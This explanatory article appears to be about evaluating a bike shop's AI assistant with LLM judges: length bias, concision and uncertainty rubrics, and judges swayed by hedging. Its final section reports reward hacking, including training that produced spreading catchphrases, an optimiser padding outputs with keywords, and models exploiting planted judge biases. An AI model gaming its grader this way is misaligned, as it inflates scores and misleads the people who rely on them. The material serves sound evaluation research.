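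*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes length from content more clearly. Six judge configurations graded answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Within a typical question, longer answers scored higher, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. Yet one model family's answers were 2.3 times as long as the other's and scored almost the same on average, 0.875 against 0.868. Lin explains that an answer covering more of the rubric is usually both longer and better, while wordier writing in general earns no extra credit. The study covered only two model families, and no human examiner graded the answers, but it shows why a correlation between length and score isn't enough to establish bias.

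A rubric can favour longer replies even if the judge doesn't. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that longer replies tended to meet more of the criteria that required something to be present, while criteria that required something to be absent had essentially no relationship with length. A rubric made up of items such as "mentions the delivery date" rewards an assistant for adding content without penalising it for length.

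### Comparing systems as if their replies were the same length

Developers first dealt with length bias mainly by correcting comparisons between whole systems. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) did this for a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a system's replies to 805 instructions with those of a baseline system. The score is the system's win rate, which was easy to manipulate. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary replies when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

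Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices. In simplified notation, it is

P(win) = logistic(M + φ × tanh(d/s) + I)

M is the overall difference in quality between the two systems, and I allows for some instructions being harder than others. The difference in length between the two replies is d, and its standard deviation is s. The tanh function makes each further increase in length matter less, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choices for that system. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and calculate what the win rate would have been with replies of equal length.

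Suppose M and I are both 0, φ is 0.6 and a system's replies are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The predicted win rate is logistic(0.6 × tanh(1)), or 61%. Setting the length term to zero lowers it to 50%, because that term accounts for the whole advantage in the regression.

On the real benchmark, the correction narrowed the range of scores between concise and detailed prompts from 22.9%–64.3% to 41.9%–51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's choices between anonymous replies, from 0.94 to 0.98.

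A developer could still exploit length control by cutting a system's weak replies to a few characters and leaving its good ones alone. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness. With this trick, one system's win rate was 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. Limiting how much the length term could explain reduced the higher figure to 12.2%, which is still too high.

Researchers still use similar adjustments. *NoeVera* (2026) adjusts rubric scores to a common length of 1,240 words, which changes none of its rankings. Zhao and colleagues used the slope from their experiment to adjust the scores of all ten systems they tested. This moved Kimi-K3 ahead of Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro into second place on one of their two sets of open-ended questions. They treat the result as a sensitivity check because the slope comes from only two of the systems and reflects content as well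 as length.

That is a sensible use for the shop too. If a new assistant wins on relevance before the length adjustment but not after it, staff should read some of its longer replies to see whether they answer more questions or just use more words. But a length-controlled score doesn't measure concision, because a successful correction gives two assistants the same score when they give the same information, even if one pads it.

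### Padding and truncating replies

To test a judge for length bias, researchers need pairs of replies where they know what the extra words add. Soumik (2026) tested five judges on two kinds of such pairs in *Judging the Judges*.

For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a reply to each of 50 questions, then a longer version of each reply that was meant to add no facts. The original replies averaged 64 words and the longer versions 178. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer reply minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. For example, a judge that never called a tie and chose the longer reply 72% of the time would score 0.72 − 0.28, or +0.44.

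For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, at sentence boundaries to about 40% of their length. Here the longer answer is more complete, so the judge should prefer it.

| Judge | Bias towards padded replies | Chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
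| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer replies, Claude slightly favoured the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All five nearly always chose the complete answer over the truncated one. Claude and GPT-4o must have responded to something other than length, but the other three may have chosen the complete answers only because they were longer.

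The padding test also has weaknesses. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the reply Gemini tried to pad came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, so the original counted as the longer reply. With 50 pairs, the margin of error could be as large as 0.27, so Claude's score of −0.12 could be chance, and Flash's +0.24 is borderline.

A much larger study appears to contradict these results. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on existing pairs of chatbot replies and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. The highest correlation was about 0.01. The 21 judges included all five of Soumik's, whose correlations were below 0.004.

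The studies measured different things. Existing pairs of replies differ in accuracy, completeness and other ways as well as length, so a preference for length may not show up if the shorter replies happen to be better. Padding is a more direct test because it changes length and is meant to keep the content constant. The prompts also differed, and Norman and colleagues warn against generalising beyond the single one they used. The shop would learn more from padding some of its own replies than from either set of figures, especially since all five of Soumik's judges date from 2025 or earlier.

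Soumik also tried a more careful method, in which the judges were prompted to reason step by step using a rubric and saw each pair in both orders. The bias towards longer replies rose for four of the five judges. GPT-4o's rose from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. The rubric covered accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, but not concision. Soumik didn't test whether adding a criterion for unnecessary text would help.

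### What to count and what to judge

Code should record the length of every reply and, for routine questions, how much longer it is than the shortest answer. It should also count sentences repeated word for word and stock phrases such as "Great question!" The shop should track the longest tenth of replies as well as the median, because an assistant that is usually brief may occasionally send a customer several screens of text.

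A program can't tell whether a customer needs every word of a reply, because it would have to recognise that one sentence repeats another in different words, or that a beginner needs an explanation that a mechanic doesn't. A judge model can do this, but asking it a general question about concision is risky. The judge in CHARM-100 missed most of the verbose replies, and the concision scores from the judge in LLM-Rubric had almost no correlation with people's scores. It would be better to have the judge quote the words that the assistant should have left out.

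The shop's rubric can tell the judge which words count as removable:

- a restatement of the customer's question
- information that the reply has already given
- background that the customer neither asked for nor needs
- stock openings, closings and disclaimers that say nothing about this customer's case

The rubric should also say not to deduct concision marks for answers, necessary steps, safety warnings, specific statements of what is unknown, or a brief greeting or apology. An advertisement for helmets is unnecessary too, but it already loses marks as off-topic under relevance, so the judge shouldn't penalize it again under concision.

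The anchors then depend on how much text the judge has quoted:

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reply contains no removable text |
| 0.5 | Removable text makes up less than half of the words |
| 0 | Removable text makes up half of the words or more |

In the 22-word reply about the tyre, the judge should quote "So you'll have it by Thursday". A program calculates that these 6 words are 27% of the reply, so the score is 0.5. The judge should not quote "Good news!" because it is a brief courtesy.

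The program can also delete the quoted words and send the rest back for a new relevance score. If relevance falls, the customer needed at least some of those words, and a member of staff should check the verdict. This procedure is untested, so the shop should try it on replies where it knows the right result. For example, it can repeat a sentence in different words, which should lower concision and leave relevance unchanged, or delete the only sentence about delivery, which should lower relevance but not concision.

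## What does an acknowledged uncertainty score measure?

Half of the bicycle assistant's reply, "The courier hasn't confirmed Thursday yet", tells the customer what the assistant doesn't know. Without it, the customer might stay at home for a tyre that doesn't come. A score for acknowledged uncertainty should reward that sentence but not "Please note that delivery times may vary". That disclaimer sounds careful, but it is true of every order and gives no information about this one.

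### Four cases

Doubt can be warranted or unwarranted, and a reply can express it or not. For the delivery date, that gives four cases:

| | The reply says Thursday is uncertain | The reply promises Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| The courier hasn't confirmed | Appropriate doubt | Unsupported promise |
| The courier has confirmed | Needless doubt | Appropriate confidence |

A judge that counts epistemic markers (phrases that signal doubt or certainty, such as "I'm not sure") can't distinguish appropriate doubt from needless doubt. Suppose 100 customers ask about delivery, and the courier hasn't set a date for 20 of them. Assistant A expresses doubt only to those 20, B to all 100, and C to none.

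| | Replies with doubt | Appropriate replies | Unsupported promises | Needless doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 |
| C | 0 | 80 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 |

The counting judge would rank B first. Counting appropriate replies puts A first but still gives C 80%, even though C misleads every customer whose date is open. The shop should therefore track the two error rates separately.

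One reply can also contain both errors. "I'm not certain that tyre fits, but it will arrive on Thursday" expresses doubt the right number of times, once, but about the wrong claim, so the judge has to check each claim.

Some judge prompts measure only how much doubt a response expresses. One in *Jagged Judges* (2026) rates hedging from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). That is a reasonable way to describe how a model writes, but a higher score isn't a better one.

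Badly placed doubt may also make people trust correct statements less. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the 36 turns in which an AI system was wrong. Acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns barely changed. When the researchers used the system's own uncertainty estimate to place the hedges, 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones were hedged. Acceptance fell by 16 percentage points on the hedged errors and by 18 points across all correct turns. Neither drop was statistically significant, but there is no sign that these hedges helped people tell correct turns from wrong ones.

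### Three things the score could measure

An uncertainty score could measure whether a reply states doubt, whether that doubt matches the available evidence, or whether it matches how often the model is right.

Judging whether a reply states doubt is the easiest part of scoring acknowledged uncertainty. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick estimated from a speaker's hedging words how likely the speaker thought a statement was. It gave higher probabilities for "almost certain" than for "unlikely", as a competent reader would.

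An acknowledged uncertainty score needs a clear definition. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two people sorted answers into hedged, qualified and assertive. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.498 at first and 1.0 after they reread the definitions and scored the answers again. But the "qualified" level covered both answers with "likely" and plain statements with no marker, so perfect agreement doesn't show that the categories were good.

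The shop mostly needs to know whether the assistant's doubt matches the evidence available when it replied, which the judge can assess if it has the records. If the assistant promises Thursday without confirmation and the tyre happens to arrive, the promise was still unsupported. A prompt in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the reply's confidence with the correct answer, and gives its lowest score to replies that are confident and entirely wrong. That standard would not penalise the promise, because the tyre did arrive on Thursday.

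The shop also has to decide how much evidence is enough, since even a confirmed delivery can be late. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) suggests telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

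which is above 0 only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.8, a mistake costs 4 points. If 95% of confirmed deliveries arrive on time, promising one has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 4, or 0.75. If only 70% of unconfirmed ones do, the expected score is −0.5. The shop can put the result in its rubric as a simple rule: a courier's confirmation justifies a plain statement, and "it usually comes by Thursday" doesn't.

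A judge can't tell from one reply whether the doubt it expresses matches the model's reliability. If the assistant writes "I'm fairly sure that tyre fits" and it does, "fairly sure" could still be too strong or too weak. Staff would have to check many "fairly sure" replies against the size chart. If 99 of 100 were right, the assistant would be too cautious, and if 60 were right, it would be overconfident. This match between doubt and reliability is worth measuring separately from the rubric.

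### Do models' expressions of doubt match their reliability?

Sadi and colleagues tested this with five open-weight models and 142 factual questions. They asked each question once in full and once without a key detail, such as the name of the person it was about. Nobody asked the models to express doubt. For the answers that the models attempted, the published percentages imply these totals:

| | Wrong | Correct |
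|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 |

Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, and unhedged answers were wrong 40% of the time. A hedge was therefore a useful warning, but 75% of the wrong answers had none, so the lack of a hedge gave little assurance that an answer was right. The true share may be lower than 75% because the researchers did not count "likely" as a hedge.

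When the key detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they answered, and 52% of those answers were wrong. The models noted the missing detail or stated an assumption about it in only 27 of the 471 attempts. A judge could catch this fault without knowing how reliable the models are, because the question shows that the detail is missing.

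The human raters initially mislabelled many requests for clarification as wrong answers. In the sample that both raters scored, both marked all 19 such requests wrong. A later audit changed 247 labels. The shop should therefore tell its raters, as well as its judge, how to treat a clarifying question.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked whether models at least use these phrases consistently. If a model always used "perhaps" when it was very confident, that would be odd, but the word would still be informative. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled further answers to the same question and calculated the share that didn't contradict it. If 6 of 20 answers contradicted "It probably fits", the confidence would be 0.7. The value of "probably" for that model and dataset is the average confidence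 of the sentences that contain it.

They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. On new questions from the same dataset, a marker's value differed from the model's confidence by an average of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets, the difference was 0.12 to 0.29. Each model's markers also had similar values, so "I think" and "probably" conveyed nearly the same confidence.

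The ranking of the markers looked more stable, with an average rank correlation between datasets of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a marker as one of the markers. Without that category, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B. Whether a model hedges at all therefore seems more informative than which hedge it uses, so the shop's rubric shouldn't score "possibly" and "probably" differently.

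Consistent answers aren't necessarily correct ones, however. An assistant that gives the same wrong tyre size every time would count as fully confident.

### EMBER and the judge's reaction to doubt

Expressions of doubt may also affect scores that are meant to measure something else. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether epistemic markers change judges' verdicts on correctness. The judges it tested are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

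The first part of EMBER has 2,000 answers by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot to factual questions. People had marked each answer correct or incorrect. GPT-4o wrote two more versions of every answer, one with a phrase such as "I am confident that" and one with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". The researchers used the 20 most common phrases of each kind in model outputs, in proportion to their frequency. The judge received the question, a reference answer and one version, and judged whether that version was correct.

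The second part has 823 instructions, each with a correct and an incorrect reply. Each reply could be plain, confident or doubtful, which makes nine combinations. The judge had to pick the correct reply and saw each pair in both orders.

The researchers measured the change in accuracy, which shows which way the markers pushed the judge, and the verdict switch rate, which is the share of verdicts that changed in either direction. If the markers turned 5 of a judge's 100 verdicts from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right, its accuracy would fall by 2 points but its switch rate would be 8%.

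The table shows how often each judge was right about GPT-4's answers, 844 of which were correct and 156 incorrect.

| Judge | Correct answers, plain | Correct answers, with doubt | Incorrect answers, plain | Incorrect answers, with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
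| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Expressions of doubt made four of the five judges more likely to call any answer wrong. This lowered their accuracy on correct answers and raised it on incorrect ones, but the gain doesn't mean they judged better. Expressions of confidence had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy on correct answers to 90.1% for Llama 3 8B and 91.2% for GPT-4o.

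The row for GPT-4 Turbo, which appears to be an exception, probably contains an error. Its 91.7% accuracy on plain incorrect answers means 143 correct verdicts. The separate results for one of the two question collections include 92 of them, which leaves 51 for the other collection, though it has only 50 incorrect answers. In the first collection, doubt lowered the model's accuracy on correct answers from 84.5% to 81.0%.

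Larger judges were generally steadier, though GPT-4o lost 19 points. GPT-4o did much better when choosing between two replies. When only the correct reply contained doubt, its accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, while Llama 3 8B's fell from 77.0% to 46.8%.

The bias could also change which system won a comparison. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added doubt to the stronger model's replies, it won 22.8%.

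Expressed confidence or doubt barely changed human raters' accuracy. Three people rated 100 answers in each version, and their accuracy was 87.3% for the plain and confident versions and 87.0% for the doubtful ones. The sample is too small to exclude a bias of a few points, but the results are hard to reconcile with a bias as large as GPT-4o's.

Some of the added phrases may have changed what the answers meant. "Seems unlikely" made up 6.7% of the expressions of doubt, and an answer that calls something unlikely arguably denies it. This could explain part of the drop for GPT-4o, but not all 19 points. Warning the judges that the markers might be deceptive reduced the bias, as did asking them to reason first, but neither removed it.

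EMBER didn't test conversations or check whether the doubt was justified. The main lesson for the shop is that expressing doubt might affect scores for the wrong criterion, such as relevance. To check this, staff could take some old replies where the size chart confirms the fit and change "that tyre fits" to "I think that tyre fits". The uncertainty score should fall, because the doubt is needless, and the relevance score should stay the same.

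### Have newer judges improved?

No one seems to have directly repeated EMBER with 2025 or 2026 judges. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. They took pairs of replies in which people preferred one to the other, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash make the preferred reply less assertive and the other more assertive. The table shows how often this reversed a verdict that the judge had originally got right.

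| Judge | Reversed verdicts |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% |
| Prometheus 7B | 68.4% |

The general-purpose reasoning models did much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Prometheus, a small model that its developers trained specifically to judge, did worst.

These figures aren't comparable with EMBER's. Making a reply less assertive doesn't necessarily add doubt, and some verdicts might have changed anyway if the judge had read the same pair twice. The researchers also dropped any pair for which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the human preference. This removed pairs whose quality had changed, but it may also have removed those in which the confident tone was most persuasive.

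Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for nine biases, but hedging wasn't one of them. In the closest test, rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical judge of Jev's kind, which returns only probabilities, from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models were less biased overall, which is encouraging, but they may still be biased for or against answers that say "I'm not sure".

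Reward models still had the problem in 2026. *One Bias After Another* tested five of them by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained the phrase. They also preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same answer stated with doubt, although the paper recommends the reverse.

### HealthBench's criteria for uncertainty

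HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, applies rubrics to expressions of doubt on a large scale. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 health conversations, and GPT-4.1 grades the responses. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and HealthBench combines these points in the same way as Autorubric.

One of HealthBench's seven themes is responding under uncertainty. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who work for a company that sells a medical assistant, give an example in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. A user demands a final answer on what is causing a headache and refuses to provide more information. The reply earns 5 points for "appropriate hedging or conditional responses for uncertain areas" and another 5 for answering the query and recommending professional advice.

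The first criterion leaves the judge to decide what "appropriate" means. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) includes more specific criteria in an example about saffron tea for mild depression. A reply loses 10 points for stating that the tea works as well as other antidepressants, and earns 7 for discussing the trial evidence while acknowledging that the effects are uncertain. The judge has much less to decide because these criteria specify the claim that the evidence doesn't support.

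A high score on the theme doesn't necessarily mean that a model handles doubt well, because the theme is a group of conversations whose rubrics also reward other qualities. In the headache example, half of the points are for something other than hedging.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by physicians on whether replies met a criterion. Physicians disagreed on 19.2% of the cases about hedging, the lowest rate of any theme, compared with 22.5% overall. These rates don't correct for chance, so part of the difference could come from how often replies passed.

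GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Its macro F1 was 0.709. Macro F1 averages a grader's performance on "met" and "not met", so the more common verdict doesn't dominate. Physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would score only 0.44. The 0.709 is for all seven themes combined, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 grades hedging.

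Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, about twice the rate when medicine itself had no clear answer (13.4%) or when nothing was uncertain (13.2%). The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but the difference is another reason to give the courier's records to the shop's raters as well as its judge.

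### When doubt conflicts with concision

Acknowledging uncertainty takes words, so an assistant could become more concise by leaving it out. A character count in the style of YapBench wouldn't distinguish useful uncertainty from padding, since "The courier hasn't confirmed Thursday yet." has 42 characters and "Please note that delivery times may vary." has 41. The shop can instead treat a sentence as padding if it would be equally true of any other order.

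Suppose the courier hasn't confirmed. Each of these replies begins with "Yes, that tyre fits your rim", and the scores for concision follow the shop's anchors:

| The rest of the reply | Concision | Acknowledged uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| "The courier hasn't confirmed Thursday yet." | 1 | 1 |
| "The courier hasn't confirmed Thursday yet. Please note that delivery times may vary." | 0.5 | 1 |
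| "Please note that delivery times may vary." | 0 | 0 |

The last row differs from the shop's original rubric, which gave "Delivery times may vary" half marks for acknowledged uncertainty, even though the same sentence would lose marks as padding under another criterion. Giving general disclaimers no credit is simpler. The reply still loses marks separately for including an empty sentence and for not telling the customer that Thursday is uncertain.

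In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) similarly warn against equating efficiency with brevity, and tell raters not to penalise explanation that clarifies uncertainty or safety. They haven't yet tested whether raters can apply the rubric consistently.

A specific doubt can also become padding if the assistant repeats it. Once the assistant has told the customer that the delivery date is uncertain, it needn't say so again unless the customer asks about delivery or the courier's status changes.

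### Anchors that require evidence

Before scoring, the judge should list each point that the customer will rely on, such as the fit and the date. For each point, it should quote the record that settles it or shows that it is open, then quote the part of the reply that addresses it. If the reply doesn't address the point, the judge should note that. If the material contains no relevant record, the judge should abstain.

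| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 1 | Identifies every open point that the customer needs to know about, and states settled points without doubt |
| 0.5 | Expresses doubt about an open point without saying what is unknown ("Thursday might be tight"), or casts doubt on a settled point |
| 0 | States an open point as fact, or gives no specific sign that it is open |

When nothing is uncertain, a plain answer scores 1, so the judge must not look for a hedge in every reply. Needless doubt scores 0.5 and an unsupported promise scores 0 because the promise could do the customer more harm, though another business might score these faults differently. If a reply has faults at two levels, the lower score applies.

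The judge should also record which fault led to a 0.5, so that staff know whether to make the assistant more specific or less cautious.

The test suggested for voice works here too, with a change to the courier's record instead of the customer's message:

| Reply | Not confirmed | Confirmed for Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, that tyre fits. The courier hasn't confirmed Thursday yet." | 1 | 0.5 |
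| "Yes, that tyre fits, and it will arrive on Thursday." | 0 | 1 |
| "That tyre might fit. The courier hasn't confirmed Thursday yet." | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the judge gives the first reply a 1 in both columns, it is probably rewarding cautious wording without checking the record. The judge should give the third reply the same score in both columns, but cite only the fit as needlessly doubtful in the first and both the fit and the date in the second.

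## What happens when a system is trained or revised to raise its score?

So far, the bicycle shop has used its scores only to measure the assistant. The shop could also use them to improve the assistant, by rewriting its instructions or training the model to score higher. The judge's mistakes then do more damage, because a process that selects replies for their scores also selects the replies that the judge overrates. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

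### How selection favours the judge's errors

Suppose a reply's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. If the assistant writes 16 replies and the shop keeps the one with the highest score, that reply will typically score about 2.5 above the average, with half of the difference coming from higher quality and half from error in the reply's favour.

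The shop still gets a better reply than it would by choosing at random, so random errors only exaggerate its progress. A systematic error is worse, because the assistant can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. Suppose 10% of replies end with "Happy riding!" and the judge scores them slightly higher than otherwise equal ones. If the shop keeps the highest-scoring of eight equally good replies each time, 57% of those it keeps will contain the phrase (1 − 0.9⁸). If the assistant learns to use the phrase that often and the shop repeats the process, the share passes 99%.

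Reinforcement learning applies this kind of pressure thousands of times. In the usual method, the model writes a group of replies to each question, the judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like those that scored above the group's average. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises while true quality falls, a definition *RubricArmor* (2026) also uses.

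Each of the shop's criteria has a shortcut:

| Criterion | Shortcut | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Echoing the question | "Let's look at whether the 700x32 fits and whether you can have it by Thursday!" |
| Voice consistency | Catchphrases | "Happy riding!" after every answer |
| Concision | Omission | "Yes, that tyre fits your rim" |
| Acknowledged uncertainty | Ritual hedging | "Some details may be subject to change" |

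Research on search engines gives some evidence that repeating a query's words can raise a model judge's relevance score. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025), GPT-4 labelled some irrelevant passages as relevant when researchers had inserted the search query or its words. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), Mackenzie found that models often confidently overrated passages that didn't meet the searcher's need.

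Catchphrases have already spread through a commercial product. After GPT-5.1 launched, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* explains that one reward signal had scored answers that mentioned such creatures above similar answers that didn't. The personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate per response of the rest. The habit also spread beyond that personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the personality and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause, mentioned goblins even more.

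Rewarding brevity can encourage a system to leave out useful information, and rewarding disclaimers can encourage boilerplate. Scoring all four criteria together makes some shortcuts less effective, since a reply that leaves out the courier's status loses marks for acknowledged uncertainty. But a system can still accept a lower score on one criterion to gain more on the others.

### Autorubric's two experiments

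Rao and Callison-Burch used rubric feedback to rewrite an agent's instructions. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote peer reviews of ten scientific papers, and Gemini 3 Flash graded them on ten yes-or-no criteria. Gemini then rewrote the instructions once, using the failed criteria as feedback. In a further check, GPT-5.4-mini graded new reviews.

| Instructions | Score from Gemini 3 Flash | Score from GPT-5.4-mini |
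|---|---|---|
| One vague line | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Rewritten from feedback | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Written by an expert | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The rewrite clearly helped, but the gain was 0.16 under the second grader, compared with 0.38 under the first. The two graders read different reviews, so this gap isn't clean evidence of Goodhart's law, although the law would predict it. The confidence intervals for the rewritten and expert instructions overlap under both graders, so the experiment doesn't show which were better. The rewritten instructions were also tested on the same papers and criteria that had produced the feedback, and not with a changed rubric.

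The reviews became less concise, which the total score did not show. Every review passed the concision criterion under the vague instructions, but only half passed after the instructions were rewritten to ask for a more detailed structure. All the reviews written with the expert's instructions passed. The model also invented details in 40% to 60% of its reviews, even though the new instructions told it to check the source.

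A rewrite can also raise the score without improving anything. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic prompt optimiser that exploited a judge's preference for certain keywords. The optimiser made the system begin every explanation with a meaningless stock passage full of those keywords, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%.

In their second experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, with Gemini's rubric score as the reward. They used 402 prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each and kept 81 for validation. On the validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 after 25 training steps, and the number of responses with full marks rose from 21 to 30. When GPT-5.4-mini judged newly generated responses, the gain was 0.023 instead of 0.039, and it could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.243). The number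 of responses with full marks rose from 25 to 26.

Step 25 was chosen because it had the highest validation score of the ten monitored checkpoints, and there was no separate test set. Goodhart's law applies again, this time to checkpoints instead of replies. By a rough calculation, picking the best of nine trained checkpoints could produce an apparent gain of nearly 0.02 even if training had changed nothing. Some of the improvement may still be real, since every checkpoint from step 15 to step 35 beat the starting model.

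By step 45, the validation score had dropped to 0.629, well below where it started. Something had gone wrong with the training other than reward hacking in the usual sense, because the decline showed up in scores from the same judge that supplied the reward. A developer should worry more about a run in which that judge's scores keep rising.

### The case for training on rubrics

A model can still learn something useful from rubric scores. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, a language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items from a reference answer. The judge was GPT-4o-mini.

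In the most successful version, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10. Compared with training on a judge's score without a rubric, this produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more convincing because the test uses multiple-choice science questions, so a model can't do better by appealing to the judge's preferences. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini also graded the final responses, so some of the gain could come from learning that judge's preferences. Much of the benefit may also come from the reference answers, because a judge that compared responses directly with those answers did nearly as well in the main tests.

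Gunjal and colleagues also tried one fixed list of general criteria for every prompt, including "response is concise", and it did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The bicycle shop's four criteria are closer to that fixed list, so the study is less encouraging for the shop than it first looks. The study didn't cover dialogue, but it gives the shop another reason to prefer specific items to broad impressions.

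### What over-optimisation looks like

Several 2026 studies followed models past the point where rising scores stopped reflecting better replies. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge not used in training, graded responses to a different set of medical questions. Scores from both judges rose at first. Around step 240, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing to 72%. When the model was trained on science rubrics, the score from Claude fell about 22 points from its peak.

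If Claude were just a consistently harsher judge, its whole curve would be lower, but it wouldn't fall while the other rose. A bias that grew as the responses changed could cause that, so the paper also examines the responses. It reports that late ones consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the judge so they knew exactly what a model could exploit. They gave a bonus for one feature at a time, such as particular words or self-praise, and the model learned to exploit it in six of eight runs. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. The bonus was large, so real biases may do less harm. Models learned to exploit a bonus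 sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good responses. "Happy riding!" could be such a feature if the assistant mostly uses it in replies that are friendly and helpful anyway.

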